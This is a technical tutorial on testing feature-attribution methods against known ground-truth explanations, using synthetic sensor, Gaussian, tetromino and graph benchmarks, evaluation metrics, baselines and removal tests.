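A tester can use a ground-truth explanation to judge which of two conflicting attributions is closer to the truth, but first has to decide how to measure closeness. In the two-feature example, it was enough to check whether the suppressor's score was zero. But hardly any score is exactly zero for a trained network with 64 input pixels, so the tester needs a metric that compares all the scores with the known answer.

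### Two explanations of ten sensors

Suppose ten sensors stand in a row and only the first three are informative. Two methods return the following scores, scaled so that each list adds up to 100.

| Sensor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Explanation A | 70 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
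| Explanation B | 16 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Explanation A gives most of the importance to one informative sensor and almost none to the other two. Explanation B ranks all three informative sensors at the top, but gives more than half of the total to the other seven. The common metrics work as follows:

- Precision among the top k features is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are important according to the ground truth. For k = 3, A's top features are sensors 1, 4 and 5, so its precision is 1/3. When k equals the number of important features, as here, this is the same as relevance rank accuracy, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed for images.
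- The ROC curve shows how many important and unimportant features a user would select as the threshold for selection falls. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a random important feature scores higher than a random unimportant one. In A, sensor 1 beats all seven unimportant sensors, while sensors 2 and 3 beat only two each. That makes 11 wins in 21 pairs, or 0.52.
- The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of important features found so far. Average precision estimates the area under it by averaging the precision at each rank where an important feature appears. In A, these are ranks 1, 7 and 8, which gives (1/1 + 2/7 + 3/8)/3 = 0.55.
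- Relevance mass accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, is the share of the total score that falls on important features. It is 0.73 for A and 0.43 for B.
- Earth mover's distance treats the scores as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn them into the ground truth, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, divide this by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. With the ground truth spread evenly over sensors 1 to 3, A scores 1 − 1.09/9 = 0.88.

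The last column of the next table is for an explanation that gives every sensor the same score, with ties broken at random.

| Metric | A | B | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 3 (rank accuracy) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Earth mover's score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

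B does better on the first three metrics, which depend only on the order of the scores, and A does better on the last two, which depend on their size. B is the better choice for a researcher who wants a complete list of informative sensors. Under the SAP, which forbids only false-positive attributions, A is arguably better. Its model may rely on sensor 1 alone, and Clark and colleagues argue that an explanation is equally correct when the model uses only some of the important features. Mass accuracy allows for this because it does not depend on how a method divides importance among the important features.

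Wilming and colleagues penalised false positives in another way in their 64-pixel benchmark. They set the lowest threshold that kept at least 90% of the unimportant features below it, and measured the precision among the features above it. With only seven unimportant sensors, none may exceed the threshold. A selects sensor 1 and B selects sensors 1 to 3, so both have a precision of 1. The metric penalises neither A's omissions nor the many small scores that B gives to unimportant sensors.

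Earth mover's distance is the only one of these metrics that takes position into account. If A's 9 points on sensor 4 were on sensor 10 instead, its mass accuracy would stay at 0.73, but its earth mover's score would fall to 0.82. Taking position into account makes sense for images, where a score just outside an object is a smaller mistake than one in the opposite corner, but not for a table of patient data whose columns could be in any order.

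AUROC can be misleading when few features are important. Suppose 5 of 1,000 pixels are informative and 50 uninformative pixels rank above all of them. The AUROC is still 0.95, because each informative pixel ranks above the other 945 uninformative ones. But none of the top five pixels is informative, and average precision is only 0.06.

### Choices that change the result

Scores can be negative, so the tester has to decide how to treat the sign. In the Gaussian example, the gradient is 0.703 for x1 and −0.711 for the suppressor x2. With absolute values, the gradient's mass accuracy is 0.50. If the tester sets negative scores to zero instead, the mass accuracy rises to 1, but only because of the sign of the noise correlation. If the correlation were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the suppressor's weight would be positive and the mass accuracy would be 0.50 again. With signed scores, the total is close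 to zero, so the ratio is meaningless. Wilming and colleagues and Clark and colleagues both use absolute values, which suits the SAP because it rules out a significant score of either sign.

For a colour image, attribution methods give each pixel three scores, one for each colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining these into one non-negative score and reported the best one for each method and metric. They also tuned the methods' settings on the benchmark itself, which they note differs from the usual practice of tuning on separate data. Their results therefore show the best each method can achieve. A user without a ground truth cannot identify the best variant, so a test meant to predict performance in ordinary use should fix these choices in advance.

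Normalisation affects only some metrics. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes none of the metrics above. But software often rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, which involves subtracting the smallest score. This raises B's mass accuracy from 0.43 to 0.56 and leaves A's unchanged, because A's smallest score is already zero.

The choice of inputs can matter just as much. In the Gaussian example, marginal SHAP has a mass accuracy of 0.33 for the input (0.5, −1), but 0.66 if the tester first averages the absolute scores over the whole dataset. Wilming and colleagues scored both individual and averaged explanations. Averaging removes noise, but it works only if the same features are informative for every input, which is not the case when a shape moves around the image. Clark and colleagues scored only test images that every suitable model had classified correctly. This makes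 the comparison between models fairer, but it leaves out wrong predictions, which users may most need explained.

A single dataset or a single trained network may give an unusual result. Clark and colleagues trained five models for each setting. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases each and reported medians and quartiles. They also included datasets without any signal, and on these no method's AUROC differed significantly from 0.5, as expected.

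### Baselines that ignore the model

A score is hard to interpret unless we know what an explanation could achieve without using the model. In the ten-sensor example, ranking the sensors at random puts at least one informative sensor in the top three 71% of the time, so A's precision of 1/3 is no evidence that its method works. Similarly, giving every sensor the same attribution is enough to reach an earth mover's score of 0.61.

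Random scores are an easy baseline to beat, because informative features often stand out in the data themselves. In the Gaussian example, an "explanation" that returns the absolute value of each feature averages 1.12 for x1 and 0.56 for x2, with a mass accuracy of 0.66. Marginal SHAP averages 0.79 and 0.40, with the same mass accuracy. The two weights are nearly equal in size, so the SHAP scores are almost proportional to the raw input. Without the absolute-value baseline, a tester might credit SHAP with finding the informative feature, when x1 just varies more than x2.

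Clark and colleagues used four baselines that use neither the model nor the target: random numbers, the absolute value of the input image, and the Sobel and Laplace edge filters. The Sobel and Laplace filters approximate the first and second derivatives of brightness, respectively, so they highlight places where brightness changes abruptly. In some settings, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all of the attribution methods.

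The best baseline depends on the metric. For example, the pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the right object. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre of the image does well on common photo datasets, because the object tends to be in the middle. Every benchmark should include random scores and the raw input as baselines, and image benchmarks should add an edge filter. If a method doesn't clearly beat all of these baselines, the results don't show that its scores depend on what the model learned.

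### An implementation for time series

Researchers who work with time series have often written their own data generators for each study. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a Python package that generates the data and calculates the metrics. Each series is the sum of a background, such as noise or a seasonal pattern, and a class-specific feature in a limited time window. The package records the window as the ground truth.

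In Baer's example, each series has 100 time points with Gaussian noise. Series in one class contain a single pulse and those in the other contain an oscillation, each in a randomly placed window of 30 points. The user trains a classifier on 200 series, runs an attribution method on 50 others and passes the scores to the package. The package calculates all the metrics in the table above except the earth mover's score, along with the pointing game and three others. It can also adjust the areas under the curves for the share of important time points, which makes results for short and long windows easier to compare. Since the functions accept any array of scores, the user can pass in random numbers or the series itself as baselines.

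The ground truth for each series is its own recorded window, which is a stricter standard than the SAP. Because the window moves from series to series, every time point is informative across the dataset as a whole, so a method could give any of them a score and still satisfy the SAP.

Baer warns that data generation can introduce unintended differences between the classes, which a model may use instead of the intended feature. Normalisation could do this in his example. The pulse raises the average of a series, but the oscillation does not, because it completes three full cycles. If the user subtracts each series' own average, the background points shift down only in the pulse class. They then contain information about the class, although the recorded ground truth marks them as unimportant.

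### What removal tests reward

Removal tests are appealing largely because they need no ground truth. Besides permutation importance, they include pixel flipping, which changes features in order of their scores and measures the effect on the model's output or performance. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every image with an average colour, trains a new model on the altered images and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on images with random pixels replaced. Remove and Debias (ROAD) avoids retraining by filling in the removed pixels from their neighbours.

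All of them assume that removing an important feature harms performance. The Gaussian example shows what follows for a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues derived pixel flipping and permutation importance for the optimal model, using squared error as the measure of performance. The output is

f = w1 · z + (w1 · η1 + w2 · η2),

so the expected squared error is (1 − w1)² plus the variance of the noise in brackets. With the standard values, this is 0.088 + 0.142 = 0.231.

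Flipping x2 means setting it to its average of zero. The model can then no longer cancel the shared disturbance, and the noise variance rises to w1² · s1² = 0.395. The error increases to 0.484, a difference of 0.25. In general, the increase is

w1² · c² · s1²,

which is zero only if the noise correlation c is zero. Permuting x2 costs twice as much, 0.51, because the shuffled values also add fresh noise with a variance of w2² · s2² = 0.253.

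For x1, flipping leaves only w2 · x2, which is unrelated to the target. The error is then 1 + 0.253 = 1.253, an increase of 1.02. Permuting x1 also adds the variance of the shuffled values, w1² · 1.8 = 0.889, for a total increase of 1.91.

The same pattern appears in accuracy, which is 96.9% for the intact model:

| Test | Accuracy without x1 | Accuracy without x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 50% | 86.8% |
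| Permutation | 50% | 80.9% |
| Removal and retraining | 50% | 86.8% |

Retraining makes no difference here, because no new model can remove the disturbance without x2.

In both calculations with squared error, the suppressor accounts for about a fifth of the total increase. Judged by these increases, an explanation that gives x2 a fifth of the importance looks better than one that gives it zero, although the SAP requires zero. Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods which highlight suppressors will appear faithful in such tests, because neither the tests nor the methods take proper account of how the features depend on one another. Wilming and colleagues go further and treat pixel flipping itself as an attribution method. On this view, a removal test compares one attribution method with another, and their agreement doesn't show that either is correct.

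When the correct explanation is known, a tester can also check the removal tests. In the 64-pixel benchmark, Wilming and colleagues scored permutation importance the same way as the other methods. Its median AUROC levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect.

A third sensor shows how the reward affects rankings. Let x3 = z + noise, where the noise has a variance of 4 and is independent of the rest. On its own, x3 predicts the target correctly 69.1% of the time. The optimal model for all three sensors has the following accuracy when the tester replaces some of them with their average:

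| Replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| x1 | 53.9% |
| x2 | 88.2% |
| x3 | 96.9% |
| x1 and x2 | 69.1% |
| x1 and x3 | 50.0% |

Whether a removal test rewards a method for highlighting the suppressor x2 can depend on whether the test removes features one at a time or cumulatively. Replacing one sensor at a time makes x2 look far more important than the informative x3, so the test favours an explanation that ranks x2 second over one that gives it zero. But pixel flipping usually removes features cumulatively. Once x1 is gone, x2 only adds noise, so removing it raises accuracy from 53.9% to 69.1%, while removing x3 lowers it to 50%. The cumulative test therefore favours the ranking x1, x3, x2.

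### Reliance by the model

Defenders of removal tests can reply that these tests measure explanations against the model, and the optimal model does rely on x2, so 0.25 is a better answer than zero. Baer presents perturbation tests as measures of how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision-making.

This is a good defence, but the tests still can't replace a known answer when the standard is association with the target. They also have problems as measures of reliance. Arras and colleagues object that altered images may be unlike the model's training data, so its response to them may be unreliable. Retraining avoids this problem, but the test then measures a different model from the one that needs explaining.

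Removal also requires a replacement value, and no choice is neutral. For the input (0.5, −1) in the two-sensor Gaussian example, the output is 1.063. Replacing x1 with zero lowers the output by 0.351 and replacing x2 with zero lowers it by 0.711, so x2, the suppressor, ranks first. The tester could instead replace each feature with its expected value given the other, which keeps the combination realistic. The output then falls by 1.063 for x1 and 0.687 for x2, so x1 ranks first.

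Studies of real tests report similar instability. Baer writes that perturbation metrics are sensitive to such implementation choices, citing Schlegel and Keim (2023), Blücher and co-authors (2024) and Šimić and co-authors (2025). He adds that he and his colleagues found systematically different results for different classes in two 2025 studies of time series. Haufe and colleagues also cite evidence that faithfulness metrics rank attribution methods inconsistently, and warn that developers could make their own method look good by choosing a favourable metric. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) treats the reliability of evaluation metrics as a research problem of its own.

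## Simulating images with known informative pixels

The derivations for the Gaussian example are possible because the optimal model is a weighted sum of two features. For a network with several layers, a tester usually has to train the model on simulated data and measure what each attribution method returns. Images are convenient because the tester can put the signal in chosen pixels and see at once whether the scores fall on them. Haufe's group has published two such benchmarks, one that extends the linear example to 64 pixels and another, XAI-TRIS, that adds three tasks a linear model cannot solve.

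### A linear benchmark with 64 pixels

In the 2022 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues built images of 8 × 8 pixels from three components:

x = λ1 · a · y + λ2 · d · ρ + λ3 · η.

- Signal. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal pattern a places it in two blobs of opposite sign, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left.
- Distractor. The disturbance ρ is a standard normal variable. The distractor pattern d places it in the upper left and upper right corners.
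- Noise. The noise η is normally distributed and affects every pixel, with a randomly drawn covariance matrix.

As in the Gaussian example, the ground truth is the set of pixels with a nonzero entry in a. The upper right corner contains the same distractor that contaminates the signal in the upper left, but no information about the class, so its pixels are suppressors. Other pixels can be suppressors too, because the noise is correlated across the image. Wilming and colleagues added the distractor mainly to make errors visible, since any importance assigned to the right half of the image is a false positive.

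They scaled the three components to the same overall size and then mixed them with factors that add up to 1. The signal factor λ1 was 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08, and the distractor and the noise shared the rest equally, so each had a factor of at least 0.46. Linear logistic regression, trained on 800 images and validated on 200, was nevertheless almost perfect at λ1 = 0.08. At λ1 = 0, validation accuracy was 50%, as expected without a signal, while training accuracy was 60%, a sign of slight overfitting.

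A simplified version shows what the optimal weights look like. Suppose each blob covers eight pixels of equal strength and the noise is independent between pixels. The distractor then occupies 16 pixels and the noise occupies all 64, so the noise variance in a pixel is a quarter of the distractor's. The table gives the weights from the formula Σ⁻¹a, scaled so the largest has size 1. The last column gives the size of each weight times the pixel's standard deviation at λ1 = 0.08, in units of the distractor's standard deviation. This product indicates the typical size of scores such as LRP's, which equal the weight times the pixel value.

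| Region | Contents besides noise | Optimal weight | Typical weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Signal and distractor | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Lower left | Signal | −1.00 | 0.53 |
| Upper right | Distractor | −0.49 | 0.55 |
| Lower right | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The model subtracts the upper right corner from the upper left, with weights of almost equal size, so a quarter of the total weight falls on pixels unrelated to the class. For scores that multiply weight by value, the share is a third.

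### Results by method

The next table compares the results for explanations averaged over all images with the suppressor's scores in the two-feature Gaussian example.

| Method | Result with 64 pixels | Suppressor's score with two features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, FIRM | Near perfect at λ1 = 0.08 | 0 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Near perfect at λ1 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | Runner-up, more variable | 0 |
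| SHAP, allowing for correlations | Moderate | 0.343 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate | 0.538 |
| LRP | Moderate | 0.711 |
| LIME | Median AUROC about 0.6 | About 0.9 |
| Permutation importance | Median AUROC about 0.6 | 0.51 (increase in squared error) |

Every method that gives the suppressor zero in the Gaussian example did well on the images, and every method that gives it a nonzero score did worse. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which replace a network's weights with patterns estimated from the data, reduce to pattern-based scores in a linear model. Anchors, which has no score in the Gaussian example, also performed poorly. In 2022, Wilming and colleagues could give only a general reason for these failures and left the theoretical study of each method to future work, which followed a year later.

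The derivations are less useful for predicting how the failing methods rank. In the Gaussian example, the gradient gives the suppressor slightly more weight than the informative feature. On single images in the benchmark, however, the gradient came third, behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution and ahead of LRP. The simplified calculation gives the same order, placing 75% of the gradient on informative pixels, compared with 67% of the weight-times-value scores.

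LRP and permutation importance gave the lower left corner much less importance than the upper right, even though the lower left contains only signal and noise. In the simplified calculation, the upper right is only slightly higher (0.55 versus 0.53), because its pixels vary more. The much larger gap in the benchmark must have other causes, and the correlated noise may be one of them.

Wilming and colleagues also tested a harder version without the lower left blob, so that only 8 of the 64 pixels were informative. The classifiers became slightly less accurate, while precision dropped sharply for the methods that assign importance to suppressors. They attribute this drop to the model relying more on the upper right, because it now has to recover the whole signal from the contaminated corner. In the simplified calculation, the informative pixels' share of the total weight falls from 75% to 51%.

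The best methods succeeded under favourable conditions. The maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these explanations. This is harmless when the signal is always in the same place, but could cause problems when its position varies.

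### Four tasks with tetrominoes

XAI-TRIS, a 2023 preprint that appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024, includes a moving signal. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. Clark and colleagues used a T and an L to define four classification tasks:

- Linear. Images in one class have a T near the top left, and those in the other have an L near the bottom right. The simulation adds the shape to the background.
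- Multiplicative. The shapes and positions are the same, but the simulation multiplies the background by 1 − α · shape, where α sets the signal strength. When the background is random noise with an average of zero, this changes the spread of the pixels inside the shape and leaves their average at zero.
- Moved and rotated. Each image contains a T or an L at a random position, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees.
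- XOR. Every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. In one class, both are brighter or both are darker. In the other, one is brighter and one is darker.

The main version has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels for each combination of task and background. Each block of a tetromino measures 8 × 8 pixels, so a shape covers 256 of the 4,096 pixels. The moved shapes are half as thick, which leaves room for more positions. A smaller version with 8 × 8 pixel images runs faster.

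In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the ground truth includes the positions of both shapes for every image, because an empty top left corner is as informative as an L in the bottom right. In the XOR task, the ground truth consists of the two visible shapes. In the moved task, it is the one visible shape, so it differs from image to image.

Clark and colleagues say that this ground truth agrees with the 2022 definition, the basis of the SAP, in the three tasks with fixed positions. This is incorrect for XOR, because each pixel, like each bit in the earlier XOR example, is uninformative on its own. FIRM would therefore give every pixel a score of zero for a perfect XOR classifier. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a broader requirement, which also accepts features associated with the target "by construction". This requirement covers the XOR task but differs from the SAP.

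The moved task departs from the SAP in a similar way. Away from the border, a T and an L cover any given pixel equally often, so only combinations of pixels reveal the class. Wilming and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2022 and called for ground truths that handle it better.

### Backgrounds and signal strength

Clark and colleagues placed the shapes on three kinds of background. The first is white noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel. The second is correlated noise, made by applying a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels to white noise. The third is greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large image database.

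The blur creates suppressors by correlating nearby pixels. Two background pixels ten pixels apart have a correlation of about 0.78, close to the 0.8 in the Gaussian example. A model can therefore use a pixel just outside a tetromino to remove much of the background inside the tetromino.

Signal strength must be tuned for each task because attribution methods have nothing to find in a model that has not learned the task. Clark and colleagues tried 20 values of α, trained ten models at each, and looked for one that gave an average test accuracy of at least 80%. They then trained five models per setting. The table lists the chosen α, followed by the range of average accuracies across the network types.

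| Task | White noise | Correlated | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 (88–90%) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.1 (86–94%) |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 (86–100%) | 0.04 (89–99%) | 0.3 (91%) |
| Moved and rotated | 0.575 (89–100%) | 0.375 (99.5–100%) | 0.6 (92–99.9%) |
| XOR | 0.1 (99.9–100%) | 0.1 (100%) | 0.2 (99.9–100%) |

In the linear task, the models did better on the correlated background than on white noise, even though the signal was weaker. Clark and colleagues suggest that the correlated pixels helped, as expected under suppression. But the two backgrounds are harder to compare because they differ in α and accuracy as well as correlation. A lower explanation score on the correlated background could be partly due to a fainter shape.

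The networks were a linear logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron with four fully connected layers, and a convolutional network with four convolutional layers. As expected, the linear model stayed at chance on the three nonlinear tasks, so only the other two appear in those rows. Clark and colleagues trained each network for 500 epochs and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

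### Which methods beat an edge filter

Clark and colleagues applied sixteen attribution methods, mostly with default settings, and compared them with their four baselines that do not use the model, including the Laplace edge filter. They scored each explanation by earth mover's distance, mass accuracy and precision among the top-ranked pixels.

Most methods performed about equally well within a given setting, and the baselines often matched or beat them. The baselines' advantage was clearest on correlated backgrounds, where the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all methods in the moved and XOR tasks. In the example images, LIME did not produce sensible maps for any task or network, and no method placed most of its importance inside the tetrominoes, although the shapes were often recognisable. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task, as they had in 2022, but no method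 was best overall.

The simulation settings help explain why the Laplace filter scored best in some tasks and not others. Ignoring the slight blur at the shapes' edges, the brightness of a tetromino on the correlated background is about 0.08 standard deviations of the background in the linear task, 0.3 in XOR and almost 5 in the moved task. The filter responds weakly to smooth backgrounds and strongly to edges, which increases this contrast about sevenfold. The shapes therefore stand out in the XOR and moved tasks but remain hidden in the linear task. The linear task's ground truth also includes the position of the absent shape, which no edge filter can detect.

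The filter's success shows that the informative pixels were easy to find without the model, but it doesn't explain what the model learned. Still, an attribution method that has access to the model but finds these pixels less reliably than the filter is little help to a user who wants to know where the information is.

Explanations also depended on the architecture. The multilayer perceptron tended to produce noisier maps than the convolutional network, especially on photographs, even when both classified an image correctly.

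On correlated backgrounds, the linear model and the perceptron often produced halos of importance just outside the tetrominoes, where we would expect suppression to produce them. The Clark and colleagues preprint shows its explanation scores only as box plots, so it gives no exact figure for how much they fell. In their 2026 whitening study, Clark and colleagues repeated the comparison on 8 × 8 images and averaged over all sixteen methods and four tasks. Average precision was lower on the correlated background than on white noise, and the three best whitening techniques brought it almost back to the white-noise level. This supports the view that correlation caused much of the loss, although whitening did not help every method.

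### Reproducing one condition

The linear task on a correlated background is a good place to start because it is closest to the Gaussian example. Clark and colleagues have published their code, and the 8 × 8 version needs neither the ImageNet photographs nor much computing power. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and deep Taylor decomposition require Python 3.7 and an old version of TensorFlow. Without these three methods, the code also runs on Python 3.10.

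1. Generate the data. For each of 10,000 images, draw 64 independent normal values and blur them with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Draw a class at random and create its tetromino. Scale all shapes and all backgrounds to the same total size over the dataset, then add them with weights α and 1 − α.
2. Record the ground truth, which here consists of the pixels of both tetrominoes.
3. Set aside 5% of the images for validation and 5% for testing, and train five models on the rest. Exclude models with a test accuracy below 80%.
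4. Run the attribution methods and the four baselines on the test images that all models classify correctly.
5. Take absolute values, compute the metrics, and plot the distribution for each method and baseline.
6. Repeat everything with the blur switched off.

The comparison between steps 5 and 6 is the main result. To test whether suppression explains it, the tester can gradually increase the blur and see whether the scores decline. It is best to do this once with α fixed and once with α adjusted to keep accuracy constant, because accuracy can change in the first case and the shape's visibility can change in the second. If the scores decline in both cases, neither change alone can explain the result.

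It also helps to vary the network, the random seed and the positions of the shapes, changing only one at a time. For example, swapping the T and the L shows whether a method gives one corner higher attribution regardless of what it contains.

### Signs of a faulty simulation

A simulation is faulty if pixels outside the ground truth reveal the class. The most direct check is to blank out every ground-truth pixel and train a new classifier on what remains. With 500 test images, an accuracy between about 46% and 54% is compatible with guessing, and a clearly higher accuracy means that the remaining pixels reveal the class. Testing each pixel separately would miss information found only in combinations of pixels and, at the usual 5% significance level, would flag about 200 of 4,096 pixels by chance.

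When the shape moves, blanking out only the tetromino leaves a T- or L-shaped hole, which reveals the class. The tester should instead blank out the rectangle around the shape, which is three blocks by two for both classes, with the same margin for the blurred edge.

Rescaling is a likely source of leaks. The journal article by Clark and colleagues describes dividing all images by the largest absolute value in the dataset, which is harmless because it scales every pixel by the same factor. The 2026 paper by Clark and colleagues describes dividing each image by its own largest value. This can make background pixels depend on the class, as in the Gaussian example, because the largest value may lie inside a tetromino.

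A linear model provides another check. If it performs above chance on the XOR task, the data contain a simpler cue than the intended one. Similarly, every model should perform at chance on new images when α is 0.

Accuracy can also show whether a task is too hard or too easy. Near 50%, the scores mostly reflect noise. A large gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the model has memorised the training images. Near 100%, the model may need only part of a shape, so precision among the top-ranked pixels can penalise an explanation for omitting pixels that the model ignores. This could have affected the scores of the XOR models, which were at least 99.9% accurate on every background. Accuracy alone is not enough for tuning, because shapes can be much more visible in one task than in another with the same accuracy.

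A ground truth can also cover only part of the usable signal. If a model for the linear task gives equal total weight to the two positions, and the tester counts only the visible shape as informative, the gradient's mass accuracy is 0.5, even though it assigns importance only to informative pixels. The blurred edges of the tetrominoes can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Clark and colleagues cut these edges off at 5% of the maximum. If a tester applied this limit to the ground truth but left the faint edges in the images, the ground truth would mark the informative pixels just outside the limit as unimportant.

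The opposite error occurs if the T and the L share a position. Pixels that belong to both shapes have the same distribution in both classes, so they are uninformative. A ground truth that includes them counts false positives as correct.

### Later tests

The two benchmarks used small linear, fully connected and convolutional networks, and most of the attribution methods date from 2014 to 2018. The results are therefore limited to those methods and models, and may not hold for newer architectures. The whitening study used the same three types of network in 2026.

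Other tests use more demanding images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) evaluates class activation maps, which highlight image regions using a network's internal activity. It places six kinds of circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, which reveals when a method returns only coarse blobs. The training and test images have different backgrounds, so a model cannot succeed by memorising scenes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a dataset of synthetic birds whose class depends on particular parts, such as beaks and wings.

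*Feature salience* (2026) compares visible and informative features in manipulated photographs and concludes that visibility influences attributions more than informativeness does.

An imperfectly trained network may not follow a data-based ground truth, so *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on handcrafted models, whose behaviour is known because it was set directly.

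## Checking that the trained model follows the ground truth

The main objection to the benchmarks so far is that their ground truth comes from the data, while an attribution method is supposed to describe a model. If a network solves the task in a way the tester did not intend, a correct explanation of that network gets a low score.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four features, A, B, C and D. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A network may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. A correct explanation of this network highlights C and D, but a benchmark that takes A and B as the ground truth counts both as errors.

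Agarwal and colleagues' *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) credits the objection to Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), and adds that a weak model may also reach the correct label for an entirely different reason. Both papers are about graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

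Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that in three common graph benchmarks a network can predict the label without using the ground truth. In one of them, each random graph has either a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring of five nodes attached to it, and the network has to tell which. Because the house has one more edge than the ring, the average number of edges per node is 2.08 in every graph with a house and exactly 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from this average, without recognising either shape.

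Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They scored integrated gradients against the official ground truth and against a new one, the nodes with more than three edges. For a graph echo state network, the AUROC was 0.776 against the official ground truth and 1.0 against the new one. For a graph isomorphism network, it was 1.0 against the official one and 0.412 against the new one. The two networks seem to have solved the same task in different ways.

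The edge counts prove that a second route exists, but the evidence for which network used it comes from attribution methods, which can disagree. For the graph isomorphism network on another of the benchmarks, integrated gradients matched the new answer better than the official one (1.0 versus 0.863), while a class activation map matched the official one better (0.954 versus 0.822). A tester therefore needs evidence about the route that does not come from the methods under test.

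### Comparing accuracy with the optimum

The easiest check is to compare the network's accuracy with that of the Bayes-optimal model. Suppose that A and B are independent standard normal variables, and the label is positive when A + B is positive. If C and D have a correlation of 0.99 with A and B, a model that uses C + D is right 95.5% of the time. A model that uses A + B is always right, so an accuracy of 99.9% rules out reliance on C and D alone. If C and D are exact copies of A and B, both models are always right, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

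In the two-sensor Gaussian example, no model that ignores the suppressor x2 can exceed 86.8% accuracy, so any higher accuracy proves that the model uses x2. The best possible accuracy is 96.9%, but a linear model within one percentage point of this can weight x2 anywhere from 0.72 to 1.31 times as heavily as x1. High accuracy therefore shows that the model uses both sensors, but gives only a rough idea of their relative importance.

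Some benchmarks rely on the model's accuracy without calculating the optimal accuracy. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, which places shapes on *Where's Waldo?* scenes, assumes that models with about 99% accuracy rely on the shapes, because every class has the same distribution of backgrounds. This assumption is reasonable, but a model might recognise a triangle from a single corner, while the ground truth includes the whole shape.

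Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, generated images of simple shapes and labelled them with functions of the number of shapes of each kind, such as a weighted sum. They trained networks with accuracies above 0.93 and argued that a network which estimates the function correctly must have learned its weights. This does not follow if the counts are correlated. They then checked the ground truth with LIME, which they chose partly because researchers had tested it widely. This check is circular, because the ground truth is meant to test whether methods like LIME are correct.

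### Building data with only one route

Testers can also design the data so that a model can reach high accuracy only by using the ground-truth features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows why this takes care. An earlier benchmark by Adebayo and co-authors paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and treated the background as the only correct explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these images, it achieved high accuracy when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal.

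Their own procedure weakens the original features first. For a task with two classes, it has two steps:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r).
2. Add an artificial mark, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive.

A model whose expected accuracy exceeds the limit must use the watermark. With r = 0.8, a model with 90% accuracy uses the watermark but may also use the original image. With r = 0.5, the original image contains no information about the label. Random guessing reaches 60% accuracy or more on 200 test images in only about 0.3% of cases, so luck is easy to rule out.

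The ground truth has to include every region where a mark could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations often counted only the region where the class being explained has its mark, and so could reject correct attributions.

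Zhou and colleagues tested the procedure with 100 image networks, each trained to distinguish two similar bird species. The marks were local changes in blur, brightness, hue or pixel noise, or a watermark, and r was 0.5. Test accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs. They expected nearly all the importance to fall inside the marked region, but none of the five attribution methods consistently achieved this. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the importance inside it, compared with 40% for random scores.

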